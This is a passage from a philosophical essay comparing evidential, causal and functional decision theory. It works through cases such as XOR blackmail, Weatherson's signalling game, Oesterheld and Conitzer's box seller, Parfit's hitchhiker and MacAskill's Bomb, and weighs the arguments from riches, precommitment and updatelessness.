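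In another proposed case, an agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If it does, she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she is nearly certain that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had hit her, so its V is about $100 − $1,000 = −$900, and EDT recommends taking the $1. A defender of EDT can ask why she would expect to take the $1. If she expected to take the $100, EDT would recommend that, and her expectation would be just as accurate. The case does show that plain EDT can keep someone in a bad habit, but only if she already expects to follow it.

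### XOR blackmail

A harder case for EDT is XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from an earlier paper by Soares and Fallenstein. ("XOR" is a logical term meaning that exactly one of two things is true.) An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for its honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if it sent her a letter asking for the money. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

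- she doesn't have termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter;
- she has termites, and she won't pay on receiving it.

The letter includes this rule, and the predictor is never wrong. Suppose she receives it. If she pays, she doesn't have termites and loses only $1,000, but if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Under EDT, she should therefore pay. Under CDT, she should refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. She should also refuse under FDT.

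The tickle defence doesn't help here. Even if she knows all her desires and knows that she is the sort of person who pays, paying is still good news about the house once she has the letter.

Whether followers of EDT do worse depends on whom we count. Let p be the probability of termites.

| | Termites (probability p) | No termites (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
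| Someone who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Among people who receive the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000, so payers are $999,000 better off. Across everyone, with or without a letter, the average losses are

payers: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

refusers: p × $1,000,000

People who pay lose (1 − p) × $1,000 more on average than people who refuse, where p is the probability that a house has termites. If one house in ten has termites, payers lose $100,900 on average and refusers lose $100,000.

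Among people who receive the letter, those who pay do better than those who refuse, but only because the predictor writes to payers when their houses are sound and to refusers when their houses are infested. When people who get no letter are included, infestation is equally common in both groups. A defender of EDT can say that the agent has the letter, so she should compare herself only with other recipients, just as Erica, the one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, compared only people with the same evidence. On that standard, the argument from riches supports paying. But anyone who learns that an agent follows EDT can use such letters to take money from her, while an agent who follows CDT gives the predictor nothing.

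An earlier argument against EDT by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had a similar problem. In his case, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. For each game, an agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. A perfect predictor tells her beforehand whether she will win her bet. If she will win, betting on the Red Sox wins her $2 instead of $1, and if she will lose, it loses her $1 instead of $2. EDT therefore always recommends betting on the Red Sox, which loses an average of 70 cents a game, while always betting on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents.

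Wells reports that Ahmed and Price and others found a flaw in the argument. People who bet on the Red Sox do better both among those told they will win and among those told they will lose. The Yankees bet does better only if we ignore what the predictor told them. Wells adds that followers of CDT can't count on the 70 cents either. If one of them hears that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees, she should conclude that the Yankees will lose, so under CDT she should bet on the Red Sox instead.

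### Paying not to look

Followers of EDT sometimes pay to avoid free information. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. Once she has looked, EDT recommends two-boxing, whatever the box contains. A follower of EDT who foresees this expects that she will probably find the box empty if she looks. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, she expects to win $900,000 if she doesn't look and $101,000 if she does, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. But if the fee is small, she still ends up much richer than a follower of CDT, so this version doesn't support an argument from riches against EDT.

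Wells gets such an argument by adding a predictor and a light to his coin-toss game. In that game, a box holds either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. After the coin toss, the predictor forecasts whether she will buy the box. It turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and the predictor forecast that she would take the box for free. It turns the light off if the box contains the invoice and the predictor forecast that she would buy the box. Otherwise it tosses another coin to decide whether the light is on. The agent can look at the light for free before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

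Buying the box always wastes $3,000, because she could take it for free, but EDT recommends buying it once she has seen whether the light is on. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor forecast that she would, and the light would then have been off if the box contained the invoice, so the box must contain the cheque. If she takes it for free, the chance that it contains the cheque is only two thirds. Similar reasoning applies if the light is off. The evidential expected gains and losses are as follows.

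| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Takes it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

Buying is better in both columns. Before she looks, though, her choice is no evidence about the coin, so she expects to gain $1,000 by taking the box for free and to lose $2,000 by buying it. She knows that she will buy if she looks, so she pays the $2,000 fee not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells argues that this comparison is fair because a coin filled the box before the predictor did anything, so everyone had the same chance of a cheque.

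Defenders of EDT might say that its followers lose only because they can't bind themselves in advance to take the box for free. Wells answers that this can't explain why they end up poorer than followers of CDT, who can't bind themselves either and don't lose.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed denies that Wells has described a single decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT. He says the case could be any of four problems, and followers of EDT do at least as well in each. As Weatherson explains the objection, a follower of either theory who is deciding whether to look knows that she will use that theory afterwards. Followers of the two theories therefore have different evidence about a later choice that matters to the present one, so Ahmed thinks comparing them is unfair.

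Weatherson replies that Ahmed's objection would also undermine the argument from riches in Newcomb's problem. A follower of CDT expects the opaque box to be empty and a follower of EDT expects it to be full, because each knows how she will choose. If such a difference in expectations makes a comparison unfair, one-boxers can't use their average winnings against two-boxers. It is therefore hard to see how a defender of EDT can keep both Ahmed's objection and the argument from riches.

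### Weatherson's signalling game

Weatherson also offers his own case, designed to avoid Ahmed's objection. Chooser sees how a fair coin lands, then announces "Up" or "Down". Demon, who hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. Demon wants to guess correctly, and has already predicted, almost infallibly, what Chooser would say in response to each result. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows.

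| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Chooser says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Chooser says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Chooser says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Chooser says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

On heads, every theory recommends "Up", and Demon knows this. On tails, the outcome depends on what Demon predicted. If Demon expected "Up" on tails as well, Chooser's announcement gives no useful information, and Demon guesses at random. "Up" then averages 34 and "Down" averages 22. If Demon expected "Down" on tails, Demon takes "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails, so "Up" pays 40 and "Down" pays 44.

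EDT recommends "Down" because "Down" pays 44 when Demon has predicted it correctly, while "Up" pays 34 when Demon has predicted it correctly. EDT's followers get 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. Weatherson compares them with followers of Gallow's causal theory, the one Chloe reaches at the end of Gallow's dialogue. On Chloe's measure of waste, "Up" scores 22 − 34 = −12 and "Down" scores 40 − 44 = −4. "Up" wastes less, so her theory recommends it. Its followers always say "Up" and Demon always has to guess at random, so they average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

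Every Chooser who sees tails knows that she would have said "Up" on heads and that Demon predicted this. So different beliefs about what they would do on heads can't explain why followers of EDT have a lower average. They can still say that their choice on tails worked, because among people who see tails, they get 44 and followers of Gallow's theory average 34. Followers of EDT do worse on heads, where they get 40 and followers of Gallow's theory average 220, because saying "Down" on tails lets Demon infer heads from "Up". As with XOR blackmail, the ranking depends on whether we count everyone who plays or only people with the same evidence.

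The result also depends on the 400, which doesn't affect the choice on which the theories differ. If it were less than 60, followers of EDT would have the higher average, even though each theory's advice would be unchanged. Weatherson concludes that total winnings are a strange way to decide between theories based only on what can still happen from the moment of choice. He adds that his game doesn't show that followers of CDT in general do better, because causal theories differ on what to say on tails. Arntzenius's version recommends "Down", as EDT does.

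### Paying for better news

Followers of EDT pay to avoid information in Wells's game because they foresee making a bad choice later. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) describes an agent, John, who has no such later choice to prevent. His captors toss a fair coin, and will torture him if it lands tails and free him if it lands heads. They then show him a light in each of two rounds. The light is red 90% of the time after tails and green 90% of the time after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will always make the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

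Paying can't affect the coin, but Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his credence in torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. EDT therefore tells him to pay if he would give at least $100 to avoid torture.

To see where the difference comes from, imagine 200 prisoners, 100 of whom get tails. If none of them pays, they see red 200 times, 180 of them by prisoners who face torture. If they all pay, they see red 218 times, 189 of them by prisoners who face torture. The share falls from 90% to 86.7% because paying produces extra red lights for people who will go free. The captors torture 100 people either way, and the prisoners who pay also lose money.

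Lewis said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning that it recommends seeking good news instead of good results. Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right about EDT but wrong to rely on Newcomb's problem, because FDT also recommends one-boxing there, but not for the sake of good news. In John's case, CDT and FDT agree that he shouldn't pay.

Defenders of EDT have a few replies. John's credences depend on how people should reason when they don't know what time it is. According to one minority view, seeing red doesn't make torture more likely for someone who refuses than for someone who pays. Isaacs and Levinstein get around this by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. Their figure of 0.867 is for that version. They grant that EDT would probably give a different answer if it required John's choice to look best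 even after he knew he would make it. Ahmed prefers to call a theory ostrich-like only if it recommends manipulating one's beliefs directly, for instance with a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT doesn't recommend that.

None of these replies explains what John gains by paying the dollar. In XOR blackmail, followers of EDT could point out that, among people who get the letter, those who pay lose less. In John's case, payers do better only if we count sightings of a red light instead of people, and seeing more red lights doesn't make anyone better off.

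### The outlets and the stun gun

Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University* makes both theories look foolish. Professor Causey follows CDT and keeps putting his finger in the university's special outlets. Each outlet scans his brain as he approaches and predicts whether he will touch it. If it predicts that he will, it shocks him if he does and shocks him worse if he doesn't. If it predicts that he won't, it plays a pleasant melody if he does and does nothing if he doesn't. Touching is better in either case, so he touches every outlet. He always gets a shock, and nobody has ever heard the melody.

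Professor Evidentia follows EDT and wants her visitor, Neutra, to get as few shocks as possible. A device had predicted whether Evidentia would fire a stun gun at Neutra, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave Neutra twenty shocks the week before. Evidentia aims the gun at Neutra because she reasons that if she fires, Neutra will almost certainly have had one shock in total, and if she doesn't, almost certainly twenty. Neutra remembers whether she got the twenty shocks and tries to tell her. Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears because, whatever Neutra said, EDT would then recommend not firing, which Evidentia regards as terrible news about the previous week.

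Both professors can be defended in familiar ways. Causey can give the unequal-opportunity reply that all the outcomes usually open to him involve a shock, so he picks the milder one. Evidentia's defenders can use the tickle defence to argue that EDT wouldn't really recommend firing. They can also say that readers judge the case from Neutra's position and forget that Evidentia lacks her information.

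Neutra thinks both professors are irrational. The professors point out that their situations have the same structure, and ask her for a rule that implies they are both irrational. Elga doesn't think she needs one. He suspects that readers imagine ordinary outlets and an ordinary smoke detector, even though the story says otherwise. He notes that both theories would imply that the professors are irrational if the professors took seriously enough the possibility that the outlets and detector were ordinary. If he is right, a theory's advice can seem absurd because of how someone describes the case, and anyone who defends CDT or EDT should also explain why the opposing intuition is so tempting.

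### An offer that followers of CDT could refuse

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The agent may buy one of them or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the agent wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the agent knows this. The agent can always avoid a loss by buying neither box, whereas Causey couldn't avoid a shock once an outlet had predicted that he would touch it.

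Whichever box the agent buys has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so the average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing.

CDT uses the agent's credences about what the seller has already done. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her credences that the seller predicted she would buy the first box, the second box and neither box, respectively, so that p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1. Each box contains money unless the seller predicted that she would buy it, so the probability of containing money is p₀ + p₂ for the first box and p₀ + p₁ for the second. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is at least 0.5. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so under CDT she should buy it. Once she has paid, she can work out that the seller probably predicted her choice and that the box is probably empty, so she regrets buying it.

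It is much harder to reply here that CDT's followers simply had worse opportunities. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can say that the million wasn't there and that she took everything she could get. But someone who buys the first box here has usually left $3 in the second, so she could have made $2, and she could have kept her dollar by buying nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that one can always design a problem that disadvantages a theory's followers by rewarding people for following a different theory, but such rewards don't make anyone give up money she could have kept. A seller who can predict the choices of CDT's followers also has a reason to make them this offer, whereas nobody profits by offering Newcomb's boxes.

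A defender of CDT can answer that buying nothing also looks wasteful. If the agent declines, the seller has usually predicted that and put $3 in each box, so the agent misses a $2 profit. That is true, but an agent who declines loses no money, while those who buy a box lose 25 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a guaranteed one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A follower of CDT expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays the 20 cents, although refusing both offers would cost her nothing. Like the follower of EDT in Wells's game, she pays to protect herself from her own later choice. She can't bind herself in advance, but neither can a follower of EDT, who loses nothing here. So if that inability doesn't excuse losing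 money in Wells's game, it doesn't excuse it here.

Several defences of CDT try to prevent the loss:

- **Choosing at random.** If the agent tosses a coin that the seller can't predict, she finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But CDT never says that she must toss the coin, and a seller who sees her do it could empty both boxes. The seller also doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 55% of the time and uses $2.10 instead of $3, CDT still recommends buying, and the buyer loses about 5 cents on average.
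- **Ratifiability.** Some philosophers say that a rational choice must still look best once the agent knows she will make it. No option passes this test. If she knows that she will buy one box, the other looks better, and if she knows that she will buy neither, both look worth buying.
- **Choosing a plan in advance.** If she follows the plan that CDT would have recommended on Monday, she refuses to pay the 20 cents. This doesn't help with the original offer, which involves only one decision.
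- **Imprecise credences.** Instead of one set of credences about the boxes, she could consider several and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. She would then buy nothing, and she would still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

The last defence works, but it requires giving up the idea that a rational agent maximises expected utility using a single set of credences. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. The offer is less damaging to two-boxing, since an agent with imprecise credences can two-box and still turn it down.

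### Whether every theory loses somewhere

Weatherson claims that for almost any pair of theories, there are problems in which one does better on average than the other. This is easy to show if a problem can reward people for the theory they follow. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a theory that tells people to choose the act that comes first in the alphabet. Its followers will be rich if a predictor pays them for following it and punishes everyone else, but nobody would take that as a reason to adopt the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best in every possible problem.

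Weatherson's claim is more interesting if we leave out such problems. His own game isn't one of them, because Demon responds to what Chooser would say, not to her theory. The cases above support his claim for EDT and causal theories. Followers of EDT do better in Newcomb's problem and with Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes. They do worse in Wells's game if his comparison is fair, in Weatherson's game against Gallow's theory, and in XOR blackmail if we count everyone. So Newcomb's problem alone isn't enough to defend EDT.

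Weatherson goes further and says that a theory's better returns in one problem don't mean much if the other theory does better in another. That seems too strict, because some losses are easier to excuse than others, so two theories can each lose money somewhere without being equally bad. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 couldn't have left with more, while a follower of CDT who buys an empty box could have kept her dollar, and John could have kept his.

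Weatherson says that his game is no objection to theories like FDT, which consider more than what can still happen from the moment of choice, though he thinks there are other arguments against them. Yudkowsky and Soares report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which followers of FDT do worse than followers of a rival theory, but they admit that they have no precise definition of a fair problem.

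## Judging acts, dispositions or policies

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by how well its followers do. Philosophers usually offer CDT and EDT as answers to the narrower question of what someone should do in her current situation. Judging by these two standards can give different results, because a way of choosing can make people rich even if some of the choices it leads to cost them money.

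In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once the agent reaches the city, paying gains her nothing, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. An agent who knows that she will keep it can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost certainly leave her behind.

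Suppose the driver recognises honest and dishonest promises equally well. Someone who would pay loses $1,000 in 99% of cases and her life in the other 1%, an average loss of $10,990. Someone who wouldn't pay loses her life in 99% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average loss of $990,000.

There are four things we could score here:

- The act of paying costs the agent $1,000 and gets her nothing, since she is already safe.
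- A disposition is a trait that shows itself in many situations. The disposition to keep such promises gets her out of the desert.
- A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing she might observe. The best policy to choose before she meets the driver includes paying if she reaches the city.
- Adopting a theory affects all her later choices, so its value depends on which problems she will face and on how other people treat the theory's followers.

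An agent can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Someone who pays the driver has a better disposition, but performs a worse act, than someone who lies, happens to be believed and then keeps her money. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a world in which people burn followers of FDT at the stake. Adopting FDT there would be a disaster, although FDT would still recommend the best policy towards the driver.

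### Binding oneself before the prediction

Defenders of CDT accept that being a one-boxer can be useful. Yudkowsky points out in his essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that even they think an agent should commit herself to one-boxing if she can do so before the predictor examines her. Her commitment would then cause the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, this would make her $979,000 better off on average, so under CDT she should be willing to pay up to that much for a way to commit.

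In the smoking lesion problem, the same agent would turn down a chance to commit to not smoking, because the commitment can't remove a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that the two problems differ in a way that matters to choice, although CDT and plain EDT each treat them alike.

They also argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding oneself takes foresight and can use up resources, whereas a follower of FDT does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. They also expect a correct theory to recommend its own use. CDT doesn't, since it recommends that an agent stop using it in future problems of this kind but keep using it in any already under way.

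A defender of CDT can answer that these are two acts with different effects. Binding oneself before the forecast causes the million to be there, but leaving the thousand behind afterwards doesn't, so it isn't odd to recommend only the first. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Burgess and Joyce accept that this makes a rational person inconsistent over time.

Joyce makes a similar point with two characters, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 into the bank accounts of people he expects to refuse $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and Rachel takes it. Rachel admits she wishes she were the refusing type, but says she is wishing for Irene's options and still doesn't approve of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky replies that a rational person never envies someone else's mere choices. In his view, it would be reasonable to envy Irene's genes if the psychologist rewarded genes,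 but the psychologist rewards only the choice he predicts, so Rachel should make the choice she envies and refuse the $1,000.

His reply is too quick. Rachel envies Irene because the psychologist expected Irene to refuse the $1,000, and he formed that expectation days ago. If Rachel refuses the money now, that may be evidence that he expected her to, but it won't cause him to have expected it. So whether she can get what she envies by doing what Irene did is the same question on which EDT and CDT disagree.

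### The daughter argument and global CDT

Yudkowsky and Soares give most weight to another argument. They think defenders of every theory would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because its followers get more of what they want. It would then be strange, they argue, if some other theory were the correct account of rationality and parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children. In their view, the argument from precommitment is persuasive because of this, since binding oneself matters only because it leads to better outcomes.

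The daughter argument is about which theory is best to adopt, and MacAskill replies that this depends on what the world is like. If long-dead predictors have filled boxes for his daughter and he doesn't know what they contain, he should hope that she follows EDT or FDT. If he knows the contents and she doesn't, he should hope that she follows CDT, because she will then take the extra $1,000. He would want her to use rules of thumb rather than always calculate by one of the three theories, since considering every option and every possible state of the world would take years.

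His main reply uses a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Checkmate determines who wins a chess game, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and this could be true even if people who try to apply it do less good than people who keep their promises without calculating.

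MacAskill thinks that CDT and EDT are criteria for right acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly claim that FDT is the most profitable procedure to run. If so, a defender of CDT can agree that FDT is the most profitable procedure and still think that two-boxing is the right act. MacAskill also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between measuring winnings over a lifetime, average winnings if the agent faces one problem repeatedly, and winnings in worlds where she would have observed something different.

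MacAskill proposes "global" CDT, which evaluates acts, dispositions, rules and anything else by their causal expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act while being a cooperator is the right disposition to have, for instance because other people may recognise cooperators or give more opportunities to those who have cooperated before. He doesn't think this makes anything both rational and irrational, because the act and the disposition are different things.

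Global CDT gives a neat account of Newcomb's problem, on which it is right to become a one-boxer before the forecast and to take both boxes after it. It is less helpful in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The game happens only once, and an agent who turns herself into a cooperator doesn't change her twin, so none of MacAskill's reasons for being a cooperator applies. Global CDT would recommend becoming a cooperator only if doing so could affect the twin, for example if someone were going to create the twin by copying her afterwards.

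Abram Demski, who defends theories like FDT, replies in comments on MacAskill's essay that distinguishing the levels doesn't show that they can conflict. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should choose the best acts. If followers of CDT or EDT could choose a procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT, while followers of FDT would keep it. But this shows a flaw in CDT only if a procedure worth adopting makes the acts it leads to rational.

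### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

David Gauthier thought there was such a connection. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he adapts a story from Hume about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better by harvesting together. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Once his neighbour has helped him, returning the help would only make him worse off. If he chooses each act by its consequences from that moment on, he won't return the help, and he knows this. He therefore can't sincerely promise to return it, and he is a poor liar, so his neighbour doesn't help him and both end up worse off.

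Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong about his reasons and should compare whole courses of action. The best one he can choose is to give a sincere assurance and then keep it. Giving the assurance and breaking it would be better still, but he can't choose that as a plan, because an assurance isn't sincere unless he intends to keep it. So when the neighbour's crops ripen, he has sufficient reason to help, even though helping will make the rest of his life go slightly worse. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker should pay the driver.

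In earlier work, Gauthier held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in the agent's interests. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objects that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can't hide their intentions. One tries to make the other his slave by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which is sensible. Then the first man has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier's view implies that it is rational for the second man to keep the coconut, even though he will die as a result.

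According to Parfit, Gauthier once accepted this, but later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit then supposes that ignoring threats had saved the man's life earlier, so under the new rule he should still die for a coconut. Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be good for the agent when he acts on it. That would save the man on the island, but it would no longer support keeping promises, because once the farmer has had his neighbour's help, he would be better off if he were not trustworthy.

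Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's argument. Gauthier originally argued from the standard view, on which a rational act is the one that can be expected to be best for the agent, and claimed this view implies that we should replace it with his own. Kagan objects that the two views are incompatible, so Gauthier's is false if the standard view is true, and if the standard view is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe. The same objection applies to any argument for FDT on the grounds that CDT recommends adopting it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they are only using CDT's advice against CDT. But they then need the premise that a true theory of rational choice must recommend its own adoption, and Parfit's cases give us reason to doubt that premise.

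FDT avoids some of the problems with Gauthier's view. In another of Parfit's cases, a man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber will see that threatening him is pointless. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that burning them is rational, because the act results from a useful disposition. FDT doesn't imply this, because the robber responds to seeing the man take the drug, and whether the man burns anything makes no difference to the robber. But FDT can agree with Gauthier about the coconut if the likelihood of a threat depends on whether the victim would give in.

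Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* defends a repaired version of Gauthier's view. Fisher grants that intuitions about cases don't give a strong reason to prefer this version to CDT, but argues that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

### Updatelessness and the transparent boxes

FDT evaluates an agent's response to a particular observation without using the credences she has after making it. This is an example of updatelessness, which means that the agent chooses the policy that looks best given her credences before her observations, and then keeps to it. Its effect is clearest in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicts that she will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full.

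Assume the forecast is right 99% of the time, and that she takes the $1,000 if she finds the second box empty. That leaves two policies to compare.

| | Forecast right (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box on seeing a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Two-box on seeing a full box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Now suppose she sees the million. She then knows that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000, so CDT and EDT both recommend two-boxing. FDT still recommends one-boxing, because it compares the average payoffs of the two policies, $990,010 and $11,000. One-boxing costs her $1,000 for certain, but it belongs to a policy worth $979,010 more on average.

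Yudkowsky and Soares explain how an agent could reason her way to this. She asks what would be true if her decision function had a different output when she sees a full box. If that output were two-boxing, the predictor would probably have forecast it and left the box empty, and she wouldn't be looking at a million dollars. When she imagines her choice changing, she imagines an accurate forecast of it changing too, though she doesn't think that her choice sends a signal into the past.

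An agent who chooses between policies instead of acts also has to value the policies as though she had not seen what is in the boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that choosing a policy while conditioning on one's observations doesn't have the desired effect. If the agent is already certain that the million is there, the policy of taking both full boxes pays $1,001,000, which is more than any alternative.

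The same paper describes FDT as updatelessness combined with an alternative notion of causality. The ordinary Newcomb's problem shows why FDT needs the second part. The agent sees nothing informative before she chooses, so she has no observation to disregard, and if she values her policy only for what it physically causes from then on, she will still two-box. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, instead develops a policy-based form of CDT that gives weight to predictors and simulations of the agent. It also does not condition on certain observations, and Barnett considers not conditioning on them a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances, as Gauthier's farmer did.

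Most people find one-boxing absurd when they can see the million in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it is equivalent to paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, which many of the same people find reasonable. In both problems, the agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if someone predicts that she will later give up $1,000. They suggest that people react differently because the money in the box is vivid, or because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. A critic can still consistently reject one-boxing and endorse paying the driver by holding that the hitchhiker's only reason to pay is moral.

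Updatelessness can also seem to ignore what an agent has learned. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He argues that she would pick avocado if she chose by her earlier credences. Demski answers that a policy can specify different acts for different observations. The policy of eating whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer looks better in advance than the policy of always eating avocado, so an updateless agent picks hummus. Updateless agents choose differently from ordinary ones only in special cases, such as when what they observe depends on how they would respond to it.

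### Bomb

MacAskill designed a case called Bomb to show how much an agent can lose by being updateless. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to forecast her choice, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the forecast was Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor left a note saying that she had forecast Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict her again.

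CDT and EDT both recommend taking Right. FDT recommends taking Left because, if her decision procedure had output "Left", the simulation would have too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100.

MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain which state she is in and what utility each option has to choose the option with the highest utility. Expected utility is a tool for dealing with uncertainty, and here there isn't any. Someone might object that nobody should be completely certain there is a bomb in front of her. MacAskill replies that we could restate the principle for near-certainty, and that an agent may be certain of her own evidence anyway.

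Demski replies that we should score policies before the agent sees anything, using the probabilities that define the problem. An agent who would take Left even on seeing a bomb dies in one case in a trillion trillion and otherwise pays nothing, while an agent who would take Right always pays $100. If the agent values her life at $1,000,000, the average cost of the Left policy is a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar. The Right policy is better only if she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. Demski compares MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who took an excellent bet, lost despite enormous odds in his favor, and now thinks the bet was irrational.

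Demski also suggests that nobody should describe a decision problem without having in mind a definite way for agents to come to face it. Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that almost everyone who would take Left finds no bomb there. Demski thinks this entitles him to count those cases. If the description were only that one box burns the agent to death and the other costs $100, it would be a completely different problem under FDT but the same one under CDT and EDT.

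Game theorists make a related distinction when they represent a problem as a tree of everything that might happen. They can look for the strategy with the best average result over the whole tree, or they can require that a strategy remain best from each point the player might reach. According to Demski, FDT's advice in Bomb corresponds to the first approach and CDT's to the second. This gives FDT's success a precise meaning, which MacAskill had said it lacked, but it doesn't explain why an agent who has reached a particular point should care about the rest of the tree.

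The gambler is also a poor comparison, because his money is already gone. The agent in Bomb is more like a gambler who has seen the dice land and can still withdraw his stake. Demski could reply that nobody would offer such good odds to a gambler who was going to withdraw. That is a good reason to be someone who doesn't withdraw, but Gauthier and Parfit disagreed about whether it is also a reason to leave the stake on the table after losing. MacAskill doesn't find it compelling to judge an agent by how well she does in possible worlds that she isn't in. He adds that EDT and CDT could also do well by such a standard if we chose the worlds to suit them.

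In the comments on MacAskill's essay, two other readers discuss a further problem, which is what the simulation saw. One says that if it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, so the real bomb must be the result of an error, and even an updateless agent should take Right. If it did see a bomb, an agent who cares only about herself might still want Right, since her choice matters to her only if she is real. The other reader answers that before opening her eyes, even this agent would want to bind herself to taking Left. But they agree that if she didn't bind herself, it would be rational for her to take Right.

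### Reading FDT as a theory of commitment

A more recent proposal treats that concession as the key to the dispute. It holds that theories such as FDT are accounts of what an agent should commit herself to, so they don't compete with CDT and EDT, which can remain theories of rational acts. The central recommendation of the FDT-like theories is to commit, as early as possible, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this general commitment pays the driver, one-boxes when she sees the million, and takes Left if she faces Bomb. She can admit that taking Left is irrational, in the sense that it is bad for her, and do it anyway out of something like loyalty to her earlier self.

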